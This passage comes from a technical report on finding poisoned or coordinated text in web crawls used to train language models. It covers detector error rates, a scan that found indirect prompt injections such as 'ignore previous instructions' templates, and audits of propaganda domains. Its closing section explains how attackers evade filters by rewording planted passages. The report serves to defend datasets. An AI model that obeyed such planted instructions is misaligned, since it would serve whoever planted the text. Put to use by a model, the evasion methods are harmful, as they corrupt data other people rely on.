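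Retrieving more documents does not solve the problem either. Each additional document is another chance for harmless words to recur, and at 20 documents TRACE raised an alarm on most harmless searches. Chen and colleagues say users should adjust the thresholds to the number of documents. They recommend TRACE only as a first screening step because of the base-rate problem.

Some of the false alarms happen because honest sources agree. When at least three retrieved passages supported the correct answer, TRACE flagged 39% of harmless searches instead of 13%. The 39% figure is rough because it comes from only 17 such sets of passages, but these false alarms are a serious concern for training data, where many pages state the same true fact.

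### Scanning an entire document collection

In the test closest to a dataset builder's task, Jin, Wang and colleagues (*CleanBase*, 2026) looked for poisoned documents without knowing which questions an attacker had targeted. Their method embeds every document in a collection and links each to its ten nearest neighbours. It keeps only links whose similarity is at least 2.5 standard deviations above the average, then flags any document in a group of three or more that are all linked to one another.

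Without the second step, the method flagged more than 99% of harmless documents in two of the collections, because almost every document has neighbours that are also neighbours of each other.

The researchers tested the method on six collections with between 5,000 and 5.4 million documents. It wrongly flagged an average of 1.9% of the harmless ones. The share of poisoned documents it missed depended on the attack:

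| Attack | Poisoned documents missed |
|---|---|
| The same plain instruction in every document | 0% |
| Passages written by a language model to support one answer | 5.7% |
| Passages with varied triggers | 16.5% |
| Passages that an algorithm adjusted individually to match the question | 34.2% |

Some results were much worse than the averages. In a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, the method missed 72.6% of the individually adjusted documents. Results also depended on the embedding model. In the same collection, the method missed 9.6% of the passages written by a language model when it used one embedding model and 92.6% when it used another. A dataset builder without an example of the campaign could not know which embedding model to choose. The method also misses any attack that uses only one or two documents per question, because it requires a group of three. Making the documents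 less alike raised the average miss rate to between 20% and 96%.

At the usual setting, 500 of the 2.68 million Wikipedia passages were poisoned. The method found about 452 of those written by a language model and flagged about 48,000 harmless passages, so around one flagged passage in 108 was poisoned. That precision is far better than most web-domain detectors would achieve in a crawl, but the poison was about 1,600 times more common than the water-filter campaign would be.

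At a false positive rate of 1.9%, a builder would delete about 41 million harmless pages from the August crawl, which would be an acceptable loss. Jin and colleagues found that such deletions did little harm in their tests. They wrote questions about documents that at least one of three detectors had wrongly flagged, and the average score for the answers fell only from 83.4 to 82.8 after CleanBase removed the documents it had flagged. The remaining documents often contained the same information.

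The false positive rate would probably be higher on the web, where thousands of people write about the same phone or recipe. The three largest collections came from Wikipedia, whose editors try to avoid several articles on one subject. The rate was 0.1% in the smallest collection and 3.4% to 4.0% in the two largest. Larger collections containing more close neighbours would explain this difference, but the collections also differed in subject.

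If the method did find the water-filter campaign, it would probably also flag many of the 750 honest pages about the filter. Losing everything about one product would hardly matter, but the same rule would apply to every subject that many people describe in similar terms. A dataset builder might therefore lose much of the web's content about popular products and common illnesses.

The 100 documents on other people's sites are harder to detect. A comment about a water filter has little effect on the embedding of a long article about kitchen repairs, so comparing whole pages would miss it. Splitting pages into 100-word passages, as Hanley and colleagues did, would separate many of the comments from the articles. But the builder would then have to compare many times more items, and a comment from a satisfied customer could still look just like one from the campaign.

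## Scans and audits of real crawls

Most of the detectors described so far ran on collections much smaller and tidier than a crawl. A few researchers have searched real crawls, or training datasets built from them, for text that somebody published with an agenda. All of them knew in advance which wording or websites to look for.

### A phrase search across 1.2 billion pages

The largest search by wording was for indirect prompt injections. These are instructions on a web page aimed at any AI system that reads it, such as an order to ignore its previous instructions and praise a product. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 release, or 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million hosts. Unlike poison, which acts when a model trains on a page, an injection acts when a model reads it, but finding either means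 looking for a few pages among billions.

The researchers collected typical phrases from papers, security reports and public demonstrations, then added variants with slightly different wording, for a total of 3,963 phrases. For "Ignore previous instructions", the variants included versions with "all" added or "instructions" replaced by "commands". Checking a page for each phrase in turn would mean reading it thousands of times, so they used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which merges all the phrases into one branching structure and reads each page only once, letter by letter. When the next letter doesn't continue the current phrase, the program jumps to the longest beginning of another phrase that matches the latest letters. The running time depends on the amount of text and hardly at all on the number of phrases.

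The search matched 27,860 passages on 999 hosts. Many were harmless quotations in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The researchers grouped matches that had the same phrase, surrounding text and position in the page, then labelled each group as a whole. They counted every match in an HTTP header (the technical lines that a server sends before the page) as an injection, since such phrases would not normally appear there. Two reviewers divided the remaining groups between them, inspected representative pages in a browser and went through unresolved cases one by one. Each then checked a sample of 200 of the other's labels. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

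The search found injections on one in 87,000 hosts, which makes them about as rare as a low-volume campaign like the water-filter one, which would be on one in 132,000 domains. Even so, almost half of the pages it flagged contained real injections. A builder can therefore manage a very low base rate if they know the wording and ordinary pages seldom use it, because there are then few enough matches for people to check. Only the backdoor version of the water-filter campaign has such wording.

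The search's recall is unknown. It could find only the phrases on its list, and Khodayari and colleagues say it may miss instructions that are implicit, disguised or in languages other than English. They call their count a lower bound. To measure recall, they would need a set of injections found by other means. Collecting that set by reading random pages would be impractical, because at the rate they measured, a reviewer would have to read about 12 million pages to find 100 with an injection. The count is probably also out of date, since they cite a Google analysis in which malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

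### One template on 1,018 hosts

The researchers also queried Censys and Shodan, two services that find servers by scanning internet addresses instead of following links. This brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. They replaced numbers and random strings with placeholders, then grouped injections whose words overlapped by more than 75%. This produced 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the injections.

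One template, which told an AI system to ignore all previous instructions and return a fixed string indefinitely, appeared on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts. Its resemblance to a low-volume campaign may be partly an artefact of sampling, because Censys contributed only about 1.1 pages per host, however many pages each site had. A header called X-LLM appeared on 1,017 hosts, probably the same servers. A server that sends such a header usually sends it with every page, so the template may have been on more pages than were sampled.

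Only 285 Common Crawl hosts had any confirmed injection, so at least 733 of the 1,018 hosts in this group must have come from the other two services. A dataset builder who searched the same half of the crawl might have seen anywhere from none of the group to about a quarter of it.

Khodayari and colleagues write that their data does not show coordination. One operator could own all 1,018 hosts, but a hosting company could also have set the header for its customers, or separate administrators could have copied it from the same blog post. Ownership traces and registration dates might help settle the question.

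Within Common Crawl, site operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites. Visitors had posted 220, in places such as comments and forums. These posts are the closest match to the 100 water-filter documents on other people's sites. They were on 1.3% of the pages (127 of 9,676) but 28% of the hosts (81 of 285), so anyone looking for low-volume campaigns should count hosts or domains rather than pages.

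Many of the injections would never get into training text. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 were in HTTP headers, which extraction programs discard, and others were in hidden comments or metadata. The researchers did not check whether any of them ended up in a dataset. They asked 13 models to summarize 100 of the pages, and models that received plain text followed the injected instruction 3.9% of the time. This test did not measure the effect of training on the same text.

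The scan also found that 1,583 of the 4,608 injections in ordinary HTML elements had disappeared from the live pages by January 2026, though the stored crawl still contained them. Of the affected Common Crawl pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in the earlier copy. A builder who learns of a campaign's wording late can therefore still search older crawls for it.

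### Searching for known domains

If investigators have already exposed a network, a dataset builder can search for its domains instead of its wording. DFRLab did this for the English-language site of the Pravda network. Common Crawl held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site's sitemap makes its pages easy to collect, and DFRLab thinks the crawler began to fetch more of them because the domain had become more valuable to it. The site still published much faster than the crawler collected. The same audit found nearly 10,000 archived pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation.

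*The Digital Poisoners*, by Brandizzi, reports a much larger count. Brandizzi, who worked on the multilingual model Teuken, searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains that earlier reports had associated with the Pravda network. Matches rose from 3,783 in 2013 to 879,992 in 2020 and 1,966,501 in 2024.

These figures probably include a lot of ordinary journalism. The English Pravda site has been growing only since 2023, but Brandizzi counted almost 900,000 documents for 2020. Ukrainian and Slovak text made up 68% of the matches. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and unrelated news outlets use the name, including a national daily in Slovakia and Ukrainska Pravda in Ukraine. If the list of 306 domains included such outlets, that would explain both the early dates and the languages.

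Brandizzi acknowledges in a footnote that only about 2.68% of the documents were "hardcore propaganda", judging by their similarity in meaning to phrases such as "NATO aggression". Even this share may be too high, since an article that debunks a propaganda claim can closely resemble it. On the other hand, the language analysis left out English because of limited computing power.

Brandizzi then looked for the same domains in Nemotron, a training dataset from NVIDIA, and found 28,918 documents. They accounted for 2 per million documents in the low-quality part of the dataset and 30 per million in the high-quality part. Brandizzi suggests that the quality filters are poor at detecting subtle propaganda. That may be right, but professional newspapers on the list would produce the same result, because quality filters are supposed to rate them highly.

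The audit with the most matches is *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked out the web addresses of outlets listed in a database of state-run and state-funded media, then searched for them in the training dataset FineWeb and its multilingual version. They found 118 million articles, which they released as WorldStateMedia. The collection includes editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled ones such as Russia's RT.

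Controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, all state media together fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages. Together, these figures imply that controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the steep rise in their share of state-media pages after 2024 to publishers blocking crawlers, which removed most of the independent pages.

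The 93% also depends on how the database classifies each outlet. The researchers applied its 2025 ratings to every year, and the database had just reclassified the US government's foreign broadcasters from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

State media supply a much larger share of the dataset's pages in some small languages: 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. About 59% of the Uyghur state-media pages come from controlled outlets, so a blocklist of only those outlets would remove around a tenth of all Uyghur pages.

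### How thinly the content is spread

The networks in these audits publish heavily on each domain, as a comparison with the injections and the water-filter campaign shows:

| Content | Pages | Domains or hosts | Average per domain or host |
|---|---|---|---|
| State media in FineWeb | 118 million | At most 1,183 web addresses | About 100,000 or more |
| English Pravda site, by November 2025 | 40,000 | 1 | 40,000 |
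| Brandizzi's listed domains, 2024 | 1.97 million | At most 306 | 6,400 or more |
| All injections in half a crawl | 9,676 | 285 | 34 |
| Injections that visitors posted | 127 | 81 | 1.6 |
| Water-filter campaign | 250 | 250 | 1 |

The audits started from domains that investigators already knew, so they measured how much content from those publishers a crawler had collected. They did not test whether a detector could have found the publishers without a list. Even success at that would be weak evidence that a detector could find a campaign with one document per domain, because a site that publishes thousands of articles provides thousands of chances for detection.

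Lists of exposed domains may also underrepresent low-volume campaigns. Investigators are more likely to notice a network that publishes millions of articles than one that publishes 250, so the absence of low-volume campaigns from these lists is not evidence that they don't exist.

### Copied text on unlisted domains

A domain list also misses text that other sites have copied. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for wording instead. They compared about 622,000 Chinese articles with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. Roughly two thirds of the articles were newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

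They represented each document by its five-word sequences and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.2. The threshold is low because web pages often surround a copied passage with advertisements, menus and other articles. Two research assistants checked the threshold by comparing sample pairs. Among pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6% involved copying, either from each other or from a third source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

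The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a blocklist of those domains would have missed most of the matches. The ten domains with the most matches held about 21,400 of these documents, less than 1% of the total, although some documents had no usable address. The ten included the websites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer.

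This search found related text scattered across a great many domains in a real training dataset. It is the best evidence so far that text comparison can work on such material at scale. But the researchers already had the source articles, and the websites had reused long sequences of words. A dataset builder looking for the water-filter campaign would have neither advantage.

The matches don't amount to a campaign, either. Most of the documents shared only some passages with an official article. Waight and colleagues think the more common explanation is that standard official language spreads across the Chinese internet, which can happen without coordination. A detector that treated every shared passage as a sign of coordination might link the biotechnology company to the machine manufacturer because both pasted the same official sentence.

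The developers of TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages, blocked domains known for spreading Russian propaganda but still found anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining text. They then divided the Russian documents into 200 clusters with Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a method that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. They deleted every cluster whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

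*TildeOpen LLM* reports no error rates for this step. The filter selects by subject, so it would probably have removed an independent journalist's report on the war along with the propaganda. Its advantage is that it requires no evidence of who wrote a page or how many domains repeat it, so it could also remove scattered documents on a subject the builder is willing to lose.

### From the dataset to the model

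Finding a text in a dataset doesn't show that it changed any model. One way to check whether a model at least trained on the text is to give it the opening and see whether it continues word for word. DFRLab tried this with the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that has no chat tuning. The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. It also completed a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster that had circulated on Glassbridge domains. Press releases on those domains load without JavaScript, unlike the other articles there.

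The same test produced nothing from the archived Doppelgänger site. It was not feasible for the Pravda network because the model's knowledge cutoff is December 2023 and most of the network's text is newer.

A word-for-word continuation is good evidence that a model has seen a text, but it doesn't show which website the text came from. Other websites may have copied the RT article, and companies send press releases to many outlets at once. A failed test is weak evidence that the text was absent, because models can reproduce only a small part of their training data. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% for a 6-billion-parameter model. The test would be useless for the water-filter campaign, since 250 documents with different wording contain no repeated passage for a model to memorise.

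Waight and colleagues ran a similar test on commercial models, using 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles. Given the first half of each phrase, the models closely reproduced the second half for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test on newer models and found much higher rates.

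To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team trained Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 additional documents. They then tuned it to follow instructions in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to Chinese-language questions that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-media articles had a smaller effect, and random Chinese web pages had the smallest.

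This is direct evidence of an effect, but the set-up made an effect more likely. The articles came at the end of the model's pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. The smallest number of documents they measured was 6,400, so the experiment can't show what effect 250 would have.

Outsiders can't retrain commercial models on different data, so the researchers compared these models' answers across languages. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers to hide which language each was written in, and had nine people choose the answer more favourable to China. On average, they chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. Messing found that every current model he tested still gives more favourable answers in Chinese. The researchers take the difference between languages as a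 sign that models pick up the government's views from Chinese training text.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) disputes this kind of explanation. It argues that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It compares seven model families before and after that step. After post-training, five of the seven leaned further towards China in Chinese than in English and two moved the other way, a split that could easily arise by chance. But before post-training, all seven leaned further towards China in Chinese, although the difference was tiny in some families. That fits the argument of Waight and colleagues quite well. The two explanations are compatible, and the available evidence doesn't settle how much each contributes.

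In any case, the dispute concerns text that makes up more than 1% of the Chinese data and a far larger share of the data on political subjects. We can infer little from it about whether a few hundred documents about a household product would have any effect.

### Volunteers who publish poison openly

Since January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain has encouraged website owners to feed corrupted text to AI companies' crawlers. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project supplies links that owners can hide in their pages. The links lead to a practically endless stream of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The project aims to make models worse in general, and Halder and colleagues found that this takes more poison as the corpus grows.

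How easy the text is to find depends on how site owners publish it. If hundreds of sites link to the project's own addresses, a dataset builder can find those links in a crawl's link lists and block the source. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plug-in for forum software, instead fetches the text and serves it from the forum's own domain, so one source can supply many domains. By default, the plug-in disallows the poisoned pages in the forum's robots.txt file, which Common Crawl's crawler obeys, so the crawler would skip them.

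When Poison Fountain launched, Landymore thought it was unclear how many sites would join and whether AI companies could easily filter out the text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found only one tarpit page in FineWeb, and that page came from a different kind of tool, so it is not evidence that Poison Fountain's code has reached a dataset.

Another group of volunteers organises in a Reddit forum that had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). In June, DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search answers included the false claim that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes the error partly to the group, which had been spreading the story about Vance, and partly to the AI mixing up its sources. The claim came through search results,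 so it doesn't show that any model had trained on the group's posts.

For now, the volunteers mostly post in one place, so their text is easy to find. If they spread the same story over 250 websites, ownership traces would not connect those sites, because the volunteers really are different people.

### What a direct test would require

None of these scans and audits involved planting a campaign across many domains of a crawl and measuring how much of it a detector could recover. Some experiments in earlier sections did part of this. Graf and colleagues added comments to stored web pages, but only to see how many would survive filtering. Jin, Wang and colleagues hid poisoned passages in collections of up to 5.4 million documents and measured recall, but they compared documents without considering which websites they came from.

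Researchers could run a full trial without touching the live web. They could write a campaign, insert it into copies of stored crawl records and give the altered crawl to people who don't know which records have changed. To imitate documents on other people's sites, they would only have to add a comment or a paragraph to an existing page. The actor's own domains are harder to imitate because each would need believable HTML, links, a server address and a history in earlier crawls. A clumsy imitation could be easier to detect than a real campaign.

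The trial would also need many campaigns, because a detector that looks for groups tends to find most of a campaign or almost none of it. A result on 250 documents from one campaign is therefore closer to one observation than to 250. Even if the trial planted 20 campaigns and the detector found them all, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Checking for false positives would take the most work. The detector would flag groups that the researchers had not planted, and some of these might be real campaigns, so someone would have to inspect at least a sample before counting them as errors. Khodayari and colleagues could check 31,206 matches by hand largely because many were near-copies that they could label together. Reviewers could not do this with groups of differently worded documents, and they would often have to find out whether a claim is true before deciding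 whether its authors are coordinating.

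## What detection costs at the scale of a crawl

Human checking would be the slowest part of such a trial and probably the largest running cost of a working detector. Computing is fairly cheap, as long as the dataset builder avoids comparing every document with every other document.

### Avoiding most of the comparisons

Khodayari and colleagues searched half of a crawl for prompt injections. That half contained about 25 million hosts, which form 308 trillion pairs. A computer that compared a billion pairs a second would need 3.6 days to compare them all, but 73 years to compare all the pairs of pages in the August 2026 crawl. Even for hosts, the test would have to be very strict for the results to be useful, because wrongly matching one pair in a million would produce 308 million false matches.

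Comparisons are far slower when a model has to read the content. In *VL-Dedup* (2026), a study of duplicate image-text records, a model took 0.437 seconds to judge one pair on a single GPU. At that speed, one GPU would need more than four million years to judge the 308 trillion pairs.

An inverted index avoids most of the work of comparing every pair of domains. It lists the domains that have each feature, and a program then compares only domains on the same list. If 150 domains have the same advertising number, their list produces 11,175 pairs. Google's Blogger number, which appears on 364,000 sites, would produce 66 billion. A builder therefore has to skip long lists, for example those with more than 1,000 domains, and will miss an actor whose domains share only common features.

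For text, MinHash saves work in a similar way, by comparing only documents that share a bucket. This misses few matches, at least among near-copies. In *SEDD*, Son, Kim and Lee (2025) compared every pair of signatures from a million news articles and found 289,229 near-duplicates. Their program found 97% of them. They considered comparing every pair impractical above 30 million documents.

When pages are compared by meaning, linking each page only to its ten nearest neighbours, as Jin and colleagues did, keeps the number of links proportional to the number of pages. On a popular subject, though, all ten neighbours of a campaign page may be legitimate pages.

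### Running times and prices

The dollar figures from here on assume rental prices of $0.05 an hour for a virtual processor core and $2 an hour for a GPU. Actual prices vary severalfold, so these figures are rough.

Khodayari and colleagues took about four weeks to collect and process roughly 200 TiB of pages with 50 parallel workers. Each worker handled about ten pages, or 1.8 megabytes, a second, which is so slow that downloading probably took longer than matching phrases. If each worker had four virtual cores, the job would cost about $6,700. They rejected machine-learning detectors as too expensive for 1.2 billion pages.

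Each time a builder learns of a new phrase to look for, a scan has to read the whole crawl again. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Infini-gram mini* by building a searchable index of the text of whole crawls. Indexing one crawl from early 2025, with 9.1 terabytes of text, took 11.8 days on a machine with 128 virtual cores and cost about $1,800. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days and cost about $184,000. The index takes up 44% as much space as the text. Counting a short phrase then takes less than half a second, and counting a 1,000-character passage takes about eight seconds. A builder who expects to hear about campaigns one at a time would do better to pay for the index than for repeated scans.

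Deduplication has become very cheap. The program by Son's team processed 1.2 trillion tokens in 2.9 hours on 32 older GPUs, which cost about $190. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) processed 2.5 billion documents, slightly more than a monthly crawl, in about five hours on eight machines. If these were the same large servers as in the paper's other tests, the run would cost about $450.

Khan, Underwood and colleagues (2024), in *LSHBloom*, saved time by replacing the usual MinHash index with Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that records whether an earlier document produced a given value, with a small chance of error. On 39 million academic documents, this took 3 hours instead of 37. They estimate that five billion documents would take 15 days instead of 200 on one machine. Their estimate that the usual index would need 277 terabytes at that size is harder to accept,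 because the 200 gigabytes they measured for 39 million documents would scale to only about 26 terabytes.

These savings have a drawback for anyone looking for coordination. A Bloom filter can show that a text has appeared before, but not where. The index by Yang and colleagues stores the hash values and the dataset they came from, but not the page or host. For the August crawl, that index would take up about 274 gigabytes. Adding an eight-byte document number to every value would double its size, but being able to list the domains that carry the same text is well worth the extra space.

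Analysing link graphs also takes little compute. Common Crawl's host graph for June to August 2026 has 235.0 million hosts and 3.1 billion links, and anyone can download precomputed PageRank and harmonic centrality scores for it. Zheng (2015), in *Analyzing a Web graph with 129 billion edges using FlashGraph*, ran 30 rounds of PageRank on a graph with about 40 times as many links in 34 minutes on one machine. Finding all the connected components, the sets of pages that links join together, took under eight minutes. *Theoretically Efficient Parallel Graph Algorithms Can Be Fast and Scalable* (2018) later reduced the time for connected components to 25 seconds on a 72-core machine.

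Zheng also divided the 2,000 most active pages in the graph into five groups. One consisted of sites that a single internet media company had developed or was selling, and another contained 121 adult pages, each on a different domain. Even a fast search that begins with the most active pages would miss a campaign that avoids links. The published graphs also vary a lot in size between releases. Common Crawl's host graph had 13.4 billion links at the start of 2026 and 3.1 billion by August, so a link missing from a later release may still exist on the website.

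No comparable measurement exists for embedding a billion web documents, but the cost can be estimated roughly. A model with 100 million parameters performs about 200 million operations per token. At 1,000 tokens per document and 100 trillion useful operations per second, embedding a billion documents would take about 560 GPU-hours, or $1,100. The one small pipeline with measured costs, in *ManufactuBERT* (2025), took 3.6 GPU-hours to compute embeddings and 280 core-hours to compute MinHash signatures. At the assumed prices, those come to $7 and $14, which also suggests that embedding is affordable, although the embedding model presumably processed fewer documents because MinHash had already removed many.

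Searching the vectors is harder than producing them. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a common type of neighbour-search index used more than a terabyte of memory by the time it held 449 million entries. Finding comments requires splitting pages into short passages, which could produce 15 billion entries for a billion pages.

Running a small language model on every page costs much more, and it still filters pages one at a time. At $0.10 per million tokens and 1,000 tokens per page, processing the August crawl once would cost $214,000. The model in *VL-Dedup* took 0.066 seconds to answer a question about one record. At that speed, processing the same number of pages would cost about $78,000.

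### Limits on outside lookups

Registration lookups are usually free, but registries and registrars limit how many requests one user can send, and the limits vary. At one request per second, checking all 33.1 million domains in the August crawl would take more than a year, while checking 200,000 suspicious ones would take just over two days. Many of the answers would also be incomplete, as Lim's team found with phishing domains.

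Hosting is easier to check because the crawl already records each server's address. Name servers require a separate lookup, but at 1,000 lookups a second, checking the whole list would take nine hours. Finding out who hosted a domain in earlier years requires older crawls or a commercial archive.

### A budget for one monthly crawl

Outside lookups and careful reading don't scale to every domain, so a detector needs stages that each pass fewer candidates to the next. The budget below is for the August 2026 crawl. The numbers of groups are guesses, since nobody has counted how many groups of domains in a crawl share two rare features.

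| Stage | Assumptions | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract account numbers, templates, links and addresses from every page | 360 TiB, at the speed of the phrase scan | 33.1 million domains | $12,100 |
| Group domains with at least two rare features in common | Skip features found on more than 1,000 domains | 100,000 groups, averaging 20 domains | $100 |
| Compare text inside each group | 65 pages per domain, 1,000 tokens per page | 10,000 groups | $150 |
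| Have a strong model read the matching pages | 20 pages per group, $5 per million tokens | 1,000 groups | $1,000 |
| Have a person review what is left | 30 minutes per group, $50 an hour | Final decisions | $25,000 |

The total in the table is about $38,000, two thirds of it for human reviewers. It excludes storage and engineering, and one engineer for a year could easily cost more than that total.

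A builder could read less data in the first stage by using only the metadata files. Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) lists these at 16.16 TiB, compared with 82.55 TiB for the full pages. But a search for account numbers or templates still requires the HTML.

Group size also affects how much compute is needed. In *VL-Dedup*, having the model judge every pair inside the groups would take 8.7 GPU-hours for 50,000 records with a cap on group size, and 55.5 without one. For a collection of product photos, the figures were 9.2 hours with the cap and 1,835 without. In the budget, the model avoids this by reading each group once instead of judging every pair.

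The table describes a search for careless actors. Suppose the 150 domains in the water-filter campaign share two rare features, and each of the three automatic steps after extraction loses a tenth of the domains that reach it. About 109 domains would reach a reviewer. Even if the reviewer caught them all, 141 of the campaign's documents would remain, including the 100 on other people's sites. To look for those 100, the builder would have to embed passages from the entire crawl. Embedding them would add only about $2,400, but the builder would no longer have ownership evidence to limit false matches.

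### How false positives change the bill

Almost all of the 100,000 groups would be harmless, so the share that reaches a person is close to the combined false positive rate of the automatic steps that follow the grouping:

| Harmless groups that reach a person | Groups to review | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 5,000 | $250,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 500 | $25,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50 | $2,500 |

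Reviewing individual pages would cost far more. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 2.14 million harmless pages, and checking them at one minute each would cost $1.8 million. At the average false positive rate of CleanBase, Jin and colleagues' detector, the cost would be about $34 million.

People can therefore realistically review only groups and the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, such as removing a large part of a small language's text.

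### Compared with the cost of training

The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens would therefore take about 800,000 GPU-hours at 400 trillion useful operations per second per GPU, and would cost $1.6 million. The $38,000 budget is about 2.4% of that. The much smaller model in *ManufactuBERT* took 408 GPU-hours to train, and at the assumed prices, deduplicating its data cost about 3% as much as the training.

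A training dataset can draw on many crawls. *Olmo 3* used 104, and extracting features from that many would cost about $1.3 million, almost as much as training the 32-billion-parameter model. A builder could avoid most of this cost by deduplicating the text first, keeping a record of the deleted copies, and going back to the HTML only for pages that might enter the dataset. The largest laboratories could afford even the full amount, since their training runs cost far more.

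### Who can pay, and what a shared list would change

Someone with a laptop can already do a little of the first stage. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, offers an index of a recent crawl with one row per page, which anyone can search by domain or language without downloading the pages. Common Crawl has also published an experimental vector for each of 52.9 million hosts, based only on their links. These are enough to check a list of suspicious domains, but they don't include account numbers or page text.

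A university group can afford a phrase scan or a text index for one crawl. An open-data project that already deduplicates billions of pages can also record which domains had the same text, for little more than the price of the disks. It would struggle to pay reviewers month after month, or to extract features from a decade of old crawls. Large laboratories can afford every stage, including a model that reads every page, and they may hold private crawls that nobody else can search.

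The features are the same whoever extracts them, so it is wasteful for every builder to repeat the first stage. Common Crawl would be a good place to do it once for everyone because it already processes every page. It has also released quality labels from IBM's GneissWeb project and a public list of the legal opt-out requests it receives. The opt-out list could be a model for publishing a blocklist of poisoned sites.

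If ten builders each spent $25,000 a month reviewing the same groups, a shared blocklist could save them up to $225,000 a month in total. Small projects would benefit most, because applying a finished list costs almost nothing. But a wrong entry in a shared list could remove a small publisher from the training data of most new models at once, instead of only one laboratory's. Each entry should therefore include the evidence and a date for another check, and site owners need a way to appeal. Domains also change hands, so an entry that was right in 2026 could wrongly exclude a new owner in 2028.

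Listing whole domains would not work for the 100 water-filter documents on other people's sites, because a builder would delete 100 mostly honest websites to remove one page or comment from each. The list would have to identify the page, or preferably the passage, so that a builder could remove the comment and keep the article.

Builders should apply the list before they deduplicate. Yang and colleagues point out that withdrawing a dataset from their index does not restore documents already rejected as duplicates of its contents. Likewise, if a poisoned copy of an old article has already replaced the clean one, deleting the poisoned copy later leaves the dataset with neither.

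## How attackers adapt, and what adapting costs them

Attackers can learn from a public blocklist which of their pages a detector caught, and change their methods before the next crawl. Whether the detector stays useful depends on how much money or work those changes require, and how much they weaken the attack's effect on the model.

### Wording

Wording is the easiest thing for an attacker to change. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) measured how much rewording helps an attacker who plants passages for a search system to find. A sybil is one of several false identities with a single owner. In a polymorphic-sybil attack, passages that seem to come from independent sources support the same wrong answer in different words. For each question, Lee and Kim had a language model write six such passages of about 100 words each. For comparison,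 they made groups of six nearly identical passages and ran the same filters on both kinds.

| Filter | Groups of copies flagged | Varied groups flagged | Harmless pairs on one subject flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of at least 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
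| Embedding similarity of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Comparing by meaning caught most of the varied groups, but it also matched 1.8% of pairs of harmless passages. At that rate, each of the 750 honest pages about the water filter would match about 13 of the others, so the honest pages would form groups too.

Varying the wording also made the attack stronger. Lee and Kim gave a model six planted passages and four ordinary ones. The model gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time when the planted passages were copies and 22.8% of the time when they were varied. With copies, it more often declined to answer or gave another wrong answer. The test used one model and 500 questions, and the model read the passages rather than training on them, so the size of the gain may not carry over. Attackers who target training data still have a reason to avoid copies, because deduplication removes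 most of them.

Generating the passages took 48 GPU-hours, or about $96 at the rental price assumed earlier. The main benchmark alone contains about 17,900 passages, so each cost roughly half a cent. The 250 water-filter documents are longer but would still cost only a few dollars. However, in an audit of 100 groups, only 76 met the strictest standard for supporting the false answer, so an attacker who wanted every document to make the claim would have to check them.

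### When the builder changes the wording

Some dataset builders have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison by planting four kinds in pages that had passed the filters, then having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

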